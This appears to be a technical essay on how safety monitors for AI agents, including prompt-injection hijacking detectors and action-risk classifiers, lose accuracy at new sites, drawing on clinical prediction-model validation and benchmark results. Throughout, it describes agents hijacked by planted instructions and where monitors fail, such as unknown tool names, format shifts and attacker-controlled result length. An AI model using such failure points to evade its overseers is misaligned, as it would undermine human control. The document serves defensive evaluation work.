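A monitor can treat each kind of session at a new site exactly as it did in testing and still get different overall results, because the site has more of some kinds and fewer of others. Medical researchers call the make-up of a group of patients its case mix. In *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) include patients' characteristics, their treatment and how common the disease is in case mix, and name differences in it as a major reason why a model's performance varies between settings. For a monitor, the case mix is the kinds of harmless and harmful sessions that occur and the share of each.

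### Error rates as weighted averages

Suppose the harmless sessions at a site fall into several kinds, and kind k makes up a share wₖ of them. If a monitor flags a share Fₖ of the sessions of kind k, its overall false-positive rate is

F = Σ wₖFₖ,

which is the average of the rates for the separate kinds, weighted by how common each kind is.

Abbasi and colleagues tested their logistic regression with tool counts at a threshold that flags 80% of the hijacked sessions in its training data. In the AgentDrift test set, it flagged 11.8% of 600 ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of 225 hard negatives. That is about 158 false alarms among 825 harmless sessions, or 19.2%. If hard negatives had made up 5% of the harmless sessions instead of 27%, the same detector at the same threshold would have had a false-positive rate of about 13%.

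AUROC against a mixture works the same way. It compares a random harmful session with a random harmless one, and the harmless one is of kind k with probability wₖ. If Aₖ is the AUROC against kind k alone, then

A = Σ wₖAₖ.

For example, a monitor might have an AUROC of 0.95 against ordinary sessions and 0.70 against hard negatives. Its overall AUROC would be 0.925 if a tenth of the harmless sessions were hard negatives, and 0.825 if half were.

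The formula can also be solved for the AUROC against one group of harmless sessions, given the overall AUROC and the AUROC against the rest. For the recurrent network trained on AgentDrift, the AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.513 to 0.645 when failed attacks counted as harmless. Failed attacks made up 93% of the harmless sessions in that larger test set, so the AUROC against them alone must have been about 0.66.

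Overall recall is the average of the recall for each kind of harmful session, weighted by that kind's share of harmful sessions. AgentDrift has 256 banking sessions in which the agent serves the attacker in every step after the injection, and 720 such sessions in each of the other four areas of work. Abbasi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing banking with the other areas, since a difference could come from the attacks rather than the work.

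Even a routine cleaning rule can change the mix of sessions. When the same researchers dropped AgentDojo runs with fewer than two tool calls, they lost 236 of 628 harmless runs but only 70 of 2,364 successful attacks. Trace length alone separates the two classes with an AUROC of 0.675, so filtering by length also changes how hard the test is. A company whose agents often finish a job in one call has many sessions of the kind this rule excludes.

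### Precision when harm is rare

In the formula for precision, πR is the share of all sessions that are true alerts and (1 − π)F the share that are false ones. Dividing the first by the second gives a form that is easier to use:

true alerts / false alerts = π/(1 − π) × R/F.

The regression with tool counts had a recall of 77.1% on the AgentDrift test set and a false-positive rate of about 19%. At an attack rate of 2%, 20 of every 1,000 sessions are hijacked. The detector would flag about 15 of those, along with about 188 of the 980 harmless ones. Its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

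The same detector has an AUROC of 0.879, which sounds much better. For at least half the alerts to be true at a 2% attack rate, recall must be at least 49 times the false-positive rate. Recall can't exceed 1, so the false-positive rate has to be about 2% or lower. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the part below 2% can contribute at most 0.02. Two detectors can therefore have almost the same AUROC and perform very differently at the only thresholds that are practical when attacks are rare.

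The table shows the regression's precision for several attack rates and three mixes of harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues report the row for 2%, and the other rows follow from the same error rates.

| Share of sessions hijacked | Ordinary harmless sessions only | AgentDrift's test mix (27% hard negatives) | Hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| 10% | 42% | 31% | 18% |
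| 2% | 11.7% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 6.2% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

About half the sessions in the AgentDrift test set are hijacked, so a developer who calculated precision on it would report 80%. At a 2% attack rate, precision ranges from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on which harmless sessions are used. The detector flags hard negatives about twice as often as it flags the test set's mix of harmless sessions, so replacing that mix with hard negatives lowers precision as much as halving the attack rate. Anyone who reports precision should therefore state both the attack rate and the mix of harmless sessions.

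The other detectors had the same problem to different degrees. At a 2% attack rate on AgentDrift, the recurrent network had a precision of 24% despite an AUROC of 0.936, partly because it caught only 68% of the attacks. Only the word counter and the step-embedding detector exceeded 50% precision, and they did so because of how the synthetic text was generated. With its released decision rule, AlignmentCheck had a precision of 7.3% on Llama and 5.4% on Claude. On AgentDojo the figures were 9.6% and 32%, though the 32% is uncertain (95% interval 20% to 59%).

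Average precision summarizes precision over all thresholds, and researchers can recalculate it for any attack rate. For the regression with tool counts, it is 0.52 at an attack rate of 10% and 0.23 at 2%, where random scores would give about 0.02. The recalculation uses every hijacked session in the test set. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded hijacked sessions until they made up 2% of the test set, and the uncertainty interval was about two and a half times as wide.

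The share of unflagged sessions that are harmful also depends on prevalence. With the regression's error rates, 0.6% of unflagged sessions would be hijacked at an attack rate of 2%, and 3% at an attack rate of 10%. The same problem arose with the Wells score, which estimates the risk of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. Among patients the score rated low-risk, 3% had a clot in the hospital outpatient group used to develop it, but 12% did in primary care, which Riley and colleagues consider too many to rule the disease out. They explain that the primary care study selected and defined suspected cases differently, which changed the patients' characteristics as well as the prevalence. A new site for a monitor will often differ in both ways too, and the formula for precision corrects only for prevalence.

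### Separating a harder mix from a worse monitor

If a monitor's AUROC falls from 0.88 in testing to 0.80 at a new site, its risk estimates may be less accurate there, or the new sessions may be harder to tell apart. Even a monitor whose risk estimates are always correct can have a lower AUROC at one site than at another. If half of the actions at a site have a 10% risk of causing harm and half have a 90% risk, its AUROC is 0.9. If half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk, its AUROC is 0.6, and no monitor with the same information could do better there.

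*External validity of risk models* (Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg, 2010) proposed benchmark values to separate the effect of case mix from errors in the model. One of them is the AUROC that the model would have on the new cases if its predicted risks were correct. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes how to calculate it. The tester draws at least 100 artificial outcomes for each new patient, using the model's predicted risk as the probability, and computes the AUROC against those outcomes. The difference between the development AUROC and the benchmark is due to case mix, and the difference between the benchmark and the observed AUROC is due to errors in the model.

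Nieboer and colleagues ran simulations in which a model had an AUROC of 0.92 in development. In one simulation, the new patients varied less, but the predictor had the same relationship to the outcome. The AUROC fell to 0.88, about equal to the benchmark, so nothing was wrong with the model. In another, the new patients varied more, but the predictor had a weaker effect. The AUROC stayed at 0.92 while the benchmark was 0.96, so the model performed worse than it should have, even though its AUROC hadn't changed.

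They found both patterns in real data when they tested a model that predicts death after brain injury in 14 studies. Its AUROC was 0.71 in development. In one study it was 0.68 against a benchmark of 0.69, so most of the small fall came from case mix. In another it was 0.72, slightly higher than in development but below the benchmark of 0.77.

The benchmark is too high when the stated risks are too extreme, which limits its use for agent monitors. The model in the second simulation had only one predictor, so refitting it could not have changed the order of the patients or raised the AUROC. The AUROC fell short of 0.96 because the stated risks were too extreme. Similarly, a monitor that gives half of all sessions a score of 0.01 and the other half 0.99 will have a benchmark of 0.99, however badly it distinguishes harmful sessions from harmless ones. The benchmark is therefore informative only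 for a monitor whose scores were well calibrated in its original test, and it cannot be calculated for a monitor that returns only a verdict.

*Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) is the largest application of the method. It tested 104 cardiovascular models on patients from clinical trials, in 158 combinations of model and trial. The median AUROC was 0.76 in development and 0.64 in the trials. The median benchmark, which is the AUROC that correct models would have had in the trials, was 0.68. The paper attributes about half of the loss to case mix. Van Calster and colleagues put the share at a third, but they mistake the benchmark for the models' own performance after an adjustment. Subtracting the medians would give two thirds, but the medians don't cover the same models, since 28 of the 104 had no published development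 AUROC. The paper's own estimate of half seems the best of the three.

The share of the loss explained by case mix also varied by disease. Models for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, fell from 0.76 to 0.70 against a benchmark of 0.71, so case mix explains nearly all of their loss. It explains about half for models of heart failure and of risk in healthy people. Trials admit patients by strict criteria, which makes the patients more alike. Safeguards that act before a monitor can similarly narrow the range of actions it receives. OpenAI's Codex monitor receives only actions that would leave the sandbox, which excludes most of the plainly safe ones. Its AUROC on the remaining actions could therefore be lower than on all actions, even if it judged each action the same way.

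Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, measure how much the validation data differ from the development data. They fit a second model, called a membership model, to predict which of the two datasets a patient comes from. Its inputs include the original model's predictors and the outcome. An AUROC near 0.5 means the two groups are hard to tell apart, so the validation tests little more than reproducibility. A high AUROC means the validation tests transportability.

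They applied this to a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that had an AUROC of 0.79 in development.

| Validation data | AUROC of the membership model | AUROC of the thrombosis model |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care, first group | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Primary care, second group | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Hospital care | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The model did best on the groups that differed more from its development data. The predicted risks in those groups were more spread out, so a rise in AUROC was to be expected. Debray and colleagues consider good results on clearly different patients to be better evidence that a model will work elsewhere than good results on similar patients.

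A membership model for traces needs carefully chosen inputs. Given the full text, it can separate any two log formats almost perfectly, though the format may have no connection with harm. Fomin's classifier, for example, identified the source dataset of a prompt 96.6% of the time. More useful inputs would be the kind of task, the kinds of action, the number of steps and whether the agent read outside content. The method also requires the development data, which a vendor may not share. Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish at least the mean and spread of their model's predictions, and a monitor's developer could do the same for the monitor's scores.

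### Which measures should carry over

A change in case mix affects only some measures. Van Amsterdam (2025) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the direction of cause and effect determines which ones. He defines a shift in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same.

| Causal structure | Medical example | What differs between sites | What should stay the same |
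|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome causes the features | Pneumonia raises temperature | How common the outcome is | Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC |
| The features cause the outcome | Age affects survival | How common each feature is | Calibration, if it was perfect |
| Something else causes both | Smoking causes yellow fingers and lung cancer | How common that cause is | Neither |

Diagnosis usually has the first structure. If pneumonia becomes more common but affects patients as before, the distribution of scores doesn't change among patients with pneumonia or among those without it. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC depend only on these two distributions, so they don't change either. But calibration fails, because a patient with a given temperature is now more likely to have pneumonia.

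Forecasting, or prognosis, usually has the second. If a clinic starts seeing older patients but survival rates at each age stay the same, a correct risk for each age remains correct. AUROC can still change because the risks may be more or less spread out, as in the example of the two sites with perfect monitors.

So if AUROC and calibration both stay the same at a new site, that is probably because the site hardly differs from the old one. Van Amsterdam considers it better evidence of a model's robustness when one measure stays the same and the other changes.

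He tested part of the theory on 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. Relative changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations involved diagnostic models, and he could not test half of the theory because the data had no usable measure of calibration. He also accepts that the categories are crude. Many diagnostic models use age, which can be a cause of the disease, and reviews have found that the recall of diagnostic tests does vary with prevalence.

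*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of medical model. A diagnostic model estimates whether a condition is present now, and a prognostic model estimates whether an event will happen within some later period. A monitor that looks for hijacking in a finished session fits the diagnostic definition, and one that estimates whether a pending deletion will destroy someone's work fits the prognostic one.

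As in diagnosis, the monitor of a hijacked session mostly infers a cause from its effects. The agent takes up the attacker's goal, which changes its tool calls, and the monitor infers the goal from those calls. If sites differed only in how often attacks succeed, recall and the false-positive rate would be the same at each site, and precision could be calculated from the formula. Abbasi and colleagues assume this when they calculate precision at a 2% attack rate.

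But harmless sessions vary in their effects. The regression flagged hard negatives more than three times as often as ordinary sessions, so its overall false-positive rate can change with the mix of sessions at a site, even if the rate for each kind stays the same. AlignmentCheck on Claude had almost the same recall on AgentDrift (87%) and AgentDojo (88%), but its false-positive rate was 31% on AgentDrift and 4% on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo traces have no separate class of hard negatives, which may explain part of the gap, though the collections differ in many other ways.

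The type of work can also be a common cause of both attacks and tool use. An agent that handles a company's outside mail encounters more planted instructions than one that formats spreadsheets, and it also has more legitimate reasons to send messages and payments. Within AgentDrift, the regression with tool counts had an AUROC of 0.79 on medical sessions and 0.93 on web sessions, although it had trained on both. A site that mainly does one type of work therefore can't assume it will get the average AUROC for all five types.

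Some monitors read causes of the hijacking as well as its effects. The planted text in a tool result helps cause the hijacking, so a monitor that relies on it is partly predicting whether the agent will obey. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers who need dependable performance use only causes or only effects as inputs where they can. AlignmentCheck reads the agent's actions but not the tool results, and its ranking held up on AgentDojo, while the word counter reads everything and its ranking didn't. This is weak evidence for the suggestion, because the word counter was also trained on AgentDrift and AlignmentCheck was not.

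So the comparison with diagnosis holds fairly well for one kind of session in one type of work. Flag rates for each kind of session are more likely to carry over than the overall rates that most papers report.

The monitor that estimates whether a pending deletion will destroy work predicts a loss from its causes, which are the action and the state of the files. If it correctly assigns a 30% risk to a certain kind of deletion, that estimate should also be right at a site where agents propose such deletions ten times as often. The monitor's AUROC may be quite different there, but that alone would be no reason to retrain it.

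The comparison with prognosis fails when something the monitor can't observe affects the outcome. Suppose one company backs up its files every hour and another never does. The same command is much less dangerous at the first company, and a monitor without information about backups will misestimate the risk for at least one of them. Van Amsterdam names changes in variables outside the model as a possible cause of poor calibration. Neither comparison fits an action that is harmful only because it breaks a company's rule, since the rule defines the harm rather than causing it or resulting from it.

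### Reweighting a test to a new site

If the flag rates for separate kinds of session carry over, a company can estimate its own overall rate without running a new test. It measures each kind's share of its traffic and puts those shares into F = Σ wₖFₖ, as in the example above where 5% of harmless sessions were hard negatives. This requires a test report that gives the rates by kind, and people who can sort a sample of the company's sessions into the same kinds.

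Sessions often don't fall into clear kinds, but a membership model can still supply the weights. It estimates m(x), the chance that a session with features x comes from the new site rather than the test collection. Each test session then gets a weight proportional to m(x)/(1 − m(x)), so sessions typical of the new site count for more. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues developed a method of this type for clinical models in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*.

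Causal direction also matters when weighting sessions. Weighting by features alone assumes that sessions with the same features have the same chance of harm at both places, as is assumed for prognosis. A change in the attack rate breaks this assumption for a hijacking monitor, so the tester should weight harmful and harmless sessions separately and then put the attack rate into the formula for precision. Abbasi and colleagues weighted one class this way, matching the successful AgentDojo attacks to the harmless runs on which model drove the agent. The AUROC of AlignmentCheck on Llama changed only from 0.930 to 0.940.

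Large weights make the estimate less certain. Suppose half of a site's harmless sessions are of a kind that accounts for only 10 of the 825 harmless sessions in a test set. Those 10 then count for half of the result. The 825 sessions provide about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

Reweighting can't make up for a kind of session that is missing from the test set. Van Amsterdam's proof that calibration carries over similarly requires that every type of case at the new site also occurred in the development data. A company can often meet this condition for harmless sessions by collecting and labeling more of its own traffic, but meeting it for harmful sessions may be impossible. All the harmful sessions in AgentDrift are hijackings by planted instructions, so reweighting AgentDrift can't estimate how often a monitor would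 catch an agent that deletes shared files through a misunderstanding.

A company can calculate only a range for its monitor's overall recall. If a share u of its harmful sessions belongs to kinds missing from the test, and recall on the other kinds is R, overall recall lies between (1 − u)R and (1 − u)R + u. With R at 77% and u at 20%, the range is 62% to 82%. The company also has to guess u, because it can't count a kind of harm that nobody has recorded.

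## New tools, log formats and agents

A new site's traces can also differ from those in the test. Its agents may call tools that did not exist when the developer built the monitor. Its software may format logs differently, and its agents may run on a different language model. Of these differences, researchers have measured the effect of new tools most carefully.

### Tool coverage

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also occurred in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues compare each call with V, the set of tool names in the harmless training traces. If test trace i has mᵢ calls, and aᵢₜ is the tool in its call number t, then

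κ = Σᵢ Σₜ 1[aᵢₜ ∈ V] / Σᵢ mᵢ,

where 1[aᵢₜ ∈ V] is 1 if the tool is in V and 0 if it isn't.

The agent in the invoice example called read_email, lookup_order and send_payment. If a monitor's training data included the email and payment tools but not lookup_order, coverage of that session is two thirds. The measure counts calls, so one new tool that agents use often lowers coverage more than twenty new tools they rarely use. It also matches tools only by name, so if the firm's payment tool were named pay_supplier, coverage would fall to one third, although the tool does the same job.

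New tasks matter much less than new tools, at least on AgentDrift. Each AgentDrift trace has an invented setting (a user, an employer, contacts and a date), and 99.3% of the test traces share their setting with a training trace, which could have inflated the scores. No detector's AUROC fell measurably when Abbasi and colleagues split the data so that no setting occurred in both the training and test data. Testing on 35 unseen tasks made no measurable difference either. All tasks in one area of work use the same tools, so coverage stayed at 100% in both tests.

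Another experiment made the detectors treat a random share of the 103 tool names in the ordinary AgentDrift test traces as unknown, leaving everything else in the traces unchanged. The logistic regression on session features, which never uses tool names, kept its AUROC of 0.830 throughout. The regression that adds tool counts started at 0.879 and fell to 0.853 at 78% coverage, 0.825 at 48%, 0.800 at 23% and 0.787 at zero. The recurrent network fell from 0.936 to 0.674.

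The ranking therefore reversed, with the network going from best of the three detectors when every tool was known to worst when none were, and the plain regression going from worst to best. The lines cross between 78% and 48% coverage, and at 48% the two regressions are level within sampling error. A company where half the tool calls go to new tools would already have lost the more elaborate detector's advantage. False alarms at the original threshold also rose.

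### Why an unknown tool misleads a detector

The detectors that lost information did worse than detectors that never had it, because the unknown tools produced inputs that training had not prepared them for. Losing the information should have made them less accurate, but not worse than detectors trained without it.

The regression standardizes each tool count by subtracting the average count in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. If agents search an inbox 0.5 times per session on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a session with no inbox search gets the value −0.5. A session with only unknown tools therefore gets a below-average value for every known tool, as if the agent had avoided them all.

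If z_A holds the standardized tool counts and z_B the session features, the regression's score, in log-odds, is

g = w_A·z_A + w_B·z_B + b.

When all the tools are unknown, z_A is the same list of numbers, c, for every session, so

g = w_B·z_B + (w_A·c + b).

The part in brackets no longer varies, so only w_B affects the ranking. But the regression fitted w_B together with the tool counts, and w_B alone ranks sessions less well than the weights that the plain regression fitted without those counts. When a whole area of work was new, the constant w_A·c also added between 1.65 and 1.90 to every score, which multiplies the stated odds of an attack by five to seven.

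The recurrent network represents each tool as a list of learned numbers, with one extra list for unknown tools. No training trace contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned to use that list. Harmless sessions from a new area of work scored 6.5 higher in log-odds than harmless training sessions, and those in the ordinary test scored 0.5 higher.

The remedy is to hide tool names at random during training, a form of dropout. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each name in the network's training traces with the unknown marker 20% of the time. For the regression, they added a second copy of the training data with all tool counts set to zero. The network's AUROC at zero coverage rose from 0.674 to 0.794. At full coverage, where the tools were known, it was 0.943, no lower than without the change.

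Even so, 0.794 is below the plain regression's 0.830. Dropout prevents much of the harm from unknown names, but it can't replace the information the detector would have gained from recognizing them. A developer who fits a separate input for each tool has little reason not to use dropout.

### A whole area of work held out

Masking changes only the names, but moving a monitor to another site also changes the work. Abbasi and colleagues therefore trained on four of AgentDrift's five areas of work and tested on the fifth, where coverage was zero.

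| Detector | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC in the held-out area, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, session features | 0.830 | 0.792–0.896 |
| Logistic regression, session features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.739–0.862 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.639–0.736 |
| Recurrent network trained with hidden names | 0.943 | 0.747–0.870 |
| Step embeddings (DriftNet design) | 0.998 | 0.904–0.959 |
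| Word counts | 0.999 | 0.980–0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 (untrained) | 0.856 | 0.829–0.925 |

The first three detectors in the table again changed rank in all five areas, while the last three kept theirs. None of the last three has an input that stays untrained until a new tool appears. For example, the step-embedding detector places an unseen tool name near names with similar meanings.

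The detectors that read text have not been shown to be ready for new tools. The same word counter and step-embedding design fell to chance level on AgentDojo. One language model wrote all five areas of AgentDrift, so wording that gives away an attack in four of them also gives it away in the fifth. Holding out an area within one collection is therefore a lenient test for any monitor that reads the text. It hardly tests transfer for AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on the other four areas.

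The plain regression's steady performance is also less reassuring because it depends partly on the length of tool results, which an attacker who writes the planted text controls. When Abbasi and colleagues removed the two features that measure this length, the regression's AUROC fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in every held-out area.

AgentDrift's completely separate tool sets are an extreme case. When researchers left out one group of tools at a time, such as banking or travel, on AgentDojo's recorded runs, the regression with tool counts did not consistently do worse than the plain one. Nobody has shown that the reversal usually happens, so it is worth testing for at a given site.

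### New websites and new subject matter

Agents that use a web browser have few tools, mostly clicking and typing, but the pages differ from site to site. In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators explored 193 real websites and labeled 4,939 actions by their consequences. Opening a page counts as safe, adding an item to a cart as low-risk, and sending an email or posting a public review as high-risk. No agent took part, so the data cover actions available on the sites but don't show which ones an agent would choose.

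They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,982 of the actions and tested it on four groups of actions. The model received a screenshot with the target element marked.

| Test actions | Number | Accuracy | Recall for high-risk actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar websites | 495 | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| New websites in familiar domains | 650 | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| New domains (social media and entertainment) | 1,669 | 75.2% | 66.8% |
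| Rarely visited websites | 143 | 84.6% | 86.0% |

The monitor performed no worse on a new website as long as it had trained on similar ones, but in a new domain it missed a third of the high-risk actions. The recall for rarely visited websites is based on only about 50 high-risk actions, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

The fine-tuned monitor's drop in performance on social media and entertainment websites probably comes from the lack of training examples from those domains, rather than from their being harder to judge. GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned for this task, caught about 40% of the high-risk actions both there and on the familiar websites, and its accuracy was no lower in the new domains.

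The format in which the monitor received the page also mattered. Zheng and colleagues trained a second version of the model on the same actions but gave it the page's underlying text structure instead of a screenshot. Its accuracy fell from 79.4% on familiar websites to 64.2% on new websites in familiar domains, while the screenshot version lost no accuracy. This may be because pages with the same purpose, such as checkout pages, look more alike than their code does.

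The untrained models in this 2025 comparison, which also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a prompted monitor can do now. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test of new domains. It introduces PolicyGuardBench, a set of 60,000 pairs of a trace and a written rule, such as one that forbids clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. The monitor must decide whether the trace breaks the rule. The traces come from one agent on five simulated websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a map and a code repository.

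Wen and colleagues trained a small model, PolicyGuard-4B, on four of the websites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each website held out in turn. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the known websites and 90.8% on the unseen one, ranging from 90.2% on the map and the forum to 91.7% on the shop. Average F1 fell from 93.2 to 90.9. In their main test, where all five websites were in the training data but no trace was used for both training and testing, the model's accuracy was 90.1%. Leaving out a whole website thus seems to have lowered accuracy little more than leaving out individual traces.

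This loss is much smaller than in WebGuard, partly because of how the data was built. The input includes the rule, so the monitor doesn't need to have learned what a forum or a shop forbids. Wen and colleagues also rewrote every action using a short list of verbs, such as click, input and scroll, so no website introduced a new kind of action. The agent and the log layout stayed the same, and GPT-4o drafted the rules for all five websites. The experiment therefore isolates a change of subject matter, and the monitor handled that change well.

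PolicyGuard-4B performed much worse on a benchmark with a different trace format. *UniGuard* reports that its F1 was 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench and 7.1 on ATBench. ATBench also asks for a general safety verdict without giving a rule to check, so the model faced a new task as well as a new format.

### The log as a measuring instrument

A hospital that replaces its glucose meters hasn't changed its patients, but it has changed the numbers that a risk model receives. Medical researchers call this predictor measurement heterogeneity. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe it with a standard model of measurement error. If X is the more exact reading and W the rougher one, then

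W = ψ + θX + ε,

where ψ is a constant shift, θ a change of scale and ε random noise. The length of a tool's result, for example, could change in each of these ways.

| Change | Medical example | Length of a tool's result |
|---|---|---|
| Shift (ψ) | A new glucose meter reads a fixed amount higher | The logging software adds a header to every result |
| Scale (θ) | Heavier people under-report their weight more | One site counts characters, another counts tokens |
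| Noise (ε) | A less precise weighing scale | The software attaches some results to the wrong calls |

In an earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues, their software attached some tool results to the wrong calls. It matched AgentDojo's tool calls to results by an identifier, which is empty in the runs with Gemini models and reused in some GPT runs. A detector would have had different inputs for these agents even if they had behaved identically. The software also cut off every result at 2,000 characters.

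Luijken and colleagues simulated a model with a single predictor. They measured the predictor with one level of precision when developing the model and another when testing it, leaving the patients otherwise unchanged. They computed the AUROC and the calibration slope, which is found by regressing the real outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. The ideal slope is 1. The predicted risks are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too close to the average if it is above 1.

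| Readings in the new data | AUROC in development | AUROC in the new data | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| Equally precise | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| More precise | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that better readings improved the ranking but made the risk estimates much less accurate. A model fitted to noisy readings learns to give them little weight, and it continues to do so when the readings become more accurate. About half of the simulated patients had the outcome, so with a slope of 3.1, a patient with a stated risk of 60% would have an actual risk of about 78%. A constant shift didn't change the ranking but made the average risk estimate wrong.

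The medical work suggests by analogy that a monitor trained on truncated logs might rank sessions better when given complete ones, but still underestimate the danger of the worst sessions. The masking experiment is the closest test of this prediction on traces, but it removed information from the logs rather than adding it.

External validation can miss a drop in performance in everyday practice if the validation data were measured with the same care as the development data. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, simulated models that had passed such a validation with an AUROC of 0.74, and found that the AUROC was as low as 0.58 with everyday measurements.

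They propose a check to run before doctors start using a model. The researcher states what the model should predict and for whom, compares the measurement procedures, and picks one predictor that clinics will measure differently. The researcher then searches the literature for a plausible range for ψ, θ and the noise, simulates the effect on performance, and reports it. In their example, the model predicts diabetes from body mass index and other predictors, and clinics will rely on patients' self-reported weight.

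The same check should be easier for traces. A company can rewrite the test traces exactly as its own software would have logged them, with the same cut-offs, missing fields and tool names, and rerun the monitor without having to guess at an error distribution.

### Training a monitor to ignore the format

Developers can try to make a monitor's output independent of the format, instead of checking the monitor on each new one. *UniGuard*, published in October 2026, starts with 1,000 cases from public safety datasets. A language model rewrites each case as a conversation, as traces of a single agent and as traces of several agents working together. With the original prompts and answers, this gives 8,482 training samples.

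The training then combines three goals. The first is the usual one of predicting the right label. A contrastive loss also pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats and pushes other cases away. Finally, a calibration penalty compares the model's confidence c in one version of a case with r, the average probability it gives to the correct label in the other versions:

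0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)².

The penalty for overconfidence is twice the penalty for the same amount of underconfidence. The closest representation to a given sample belonged to the same case 3% of the time before training and 43% of the time afterwards.

The resulting model has only 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives its F1 on two collections whose formats it had not trained on. For comparison, the first row gives our own calculation of the F1 of a monitor that flags everything, which is 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of the collection that is harmful.

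| Monitor | F1 on ATBench | F1 on PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging every trace | 66.4 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, the model before this training | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 66.5 | 81.8 |

UniGuard's gain over its starting model is very large, but much less impressive when compared with the first row. On ATBench, UniGuard's F1 is what a monitor would get by flagging every trace, and on PolicyGuardBench it is only five points better than that. F1 at a single threshold can't distinguish a monitor that has learned to recognize harm in a new format from one that has learned to flag more, but AUROC could. GPT-5.2 and AgentDoG are no more impressive on ATBench, so the collection may just be hard.

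The evidence on confidence is better. The average gap between the monitor's confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 49 to 8 points on ATBench and from 41 to 10 on PolicyGuardBench. The developers also used their own data to set a confidence threshold below which a person or a stronger model would take over. They required the monitor to decide at least 80% of cases itself. On three new collections, it decided 73% to 78%, compared with 34% to 42% without the calibration penalty.

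UniGuard's training data included agent traces, so only the layout and, on PolicyGuardBench, the written rule were new in these tests. The developers state that they do not claim the model works with new tools or new kinds of harm.

*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Safiron, a monitor that judges an agent's whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. A separate language model, the adapter, first rewrites the plan in a fixed layout, whatever its original format, and Safiron reads only the rewritten version.

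Huang and colleagues trained the adapter on 3,152 examples in ten layouts, including XML, JSON and bullet points, some with deliberate flaws such as missing keys. To test it on new layouts, they left bullet points and semicolon-separated lines out of training. The adapter still converted both accurately, according to grades from GPT-4o-mini. This is decent evidence that it can handle new layouts of the same information, but no adapter can restore a field that a site's log leaves out.

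The experiments also provide evidence on whether a monitor works on plans from a different agent. Safiron was trained on plans written by one model, Mixtral 8x22B, and its main test contains 1,672 plans from eight open models. Safiron classified 94.9% of them correctly. DeepSeek-V3, the best model in the comparison that was not trained for the task, classified 65.2% correctly. GPT-5 caught 99% of the risky plans but flagged so many harmless ones that its accuracy was 42.5%.

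The test is not fully external, though. Huang and colleagues inserted risks into the test plans with the same four methods they used for the training plans. They also filtered the training data with a classifier trained on annotations made while building the test. The filter probably mattered little, since an early version without it already reached 93.9%. The shared methods could matter more, because they may leave similar traces in both sets.

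Huang and colleagues then tested Safiron on plans from two multi-agent systems, modelled on the MetaGPT and AutoGen frameworks. This time, people edited the harmful plans by hand. Safiron classified more than 90% of the plans correctly with the adapter, and did worse without it. Each system contributed only 100 plans, so an observed accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy between 83% and 94%. The harmless plans also came from the generator that had produced the training data, so plans from a company's own agents would differ more from that data than these did.

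### Tool names or the user's request

A detector with one input per tool might learn that calls to transfer_funds are common in hijacked sessions, but that pattern is useless at a firm whose payment tool is called pay_supplier. AlignmentCheck can work with any tool name that a language model can interpret. It compares the action with the request, and both are in the trace, so it needs to learn less about the site beforehand. This is a good reason to expect such monitors to transfer better, and AlignmentCheck's success on AgentDojo is consistent with that.

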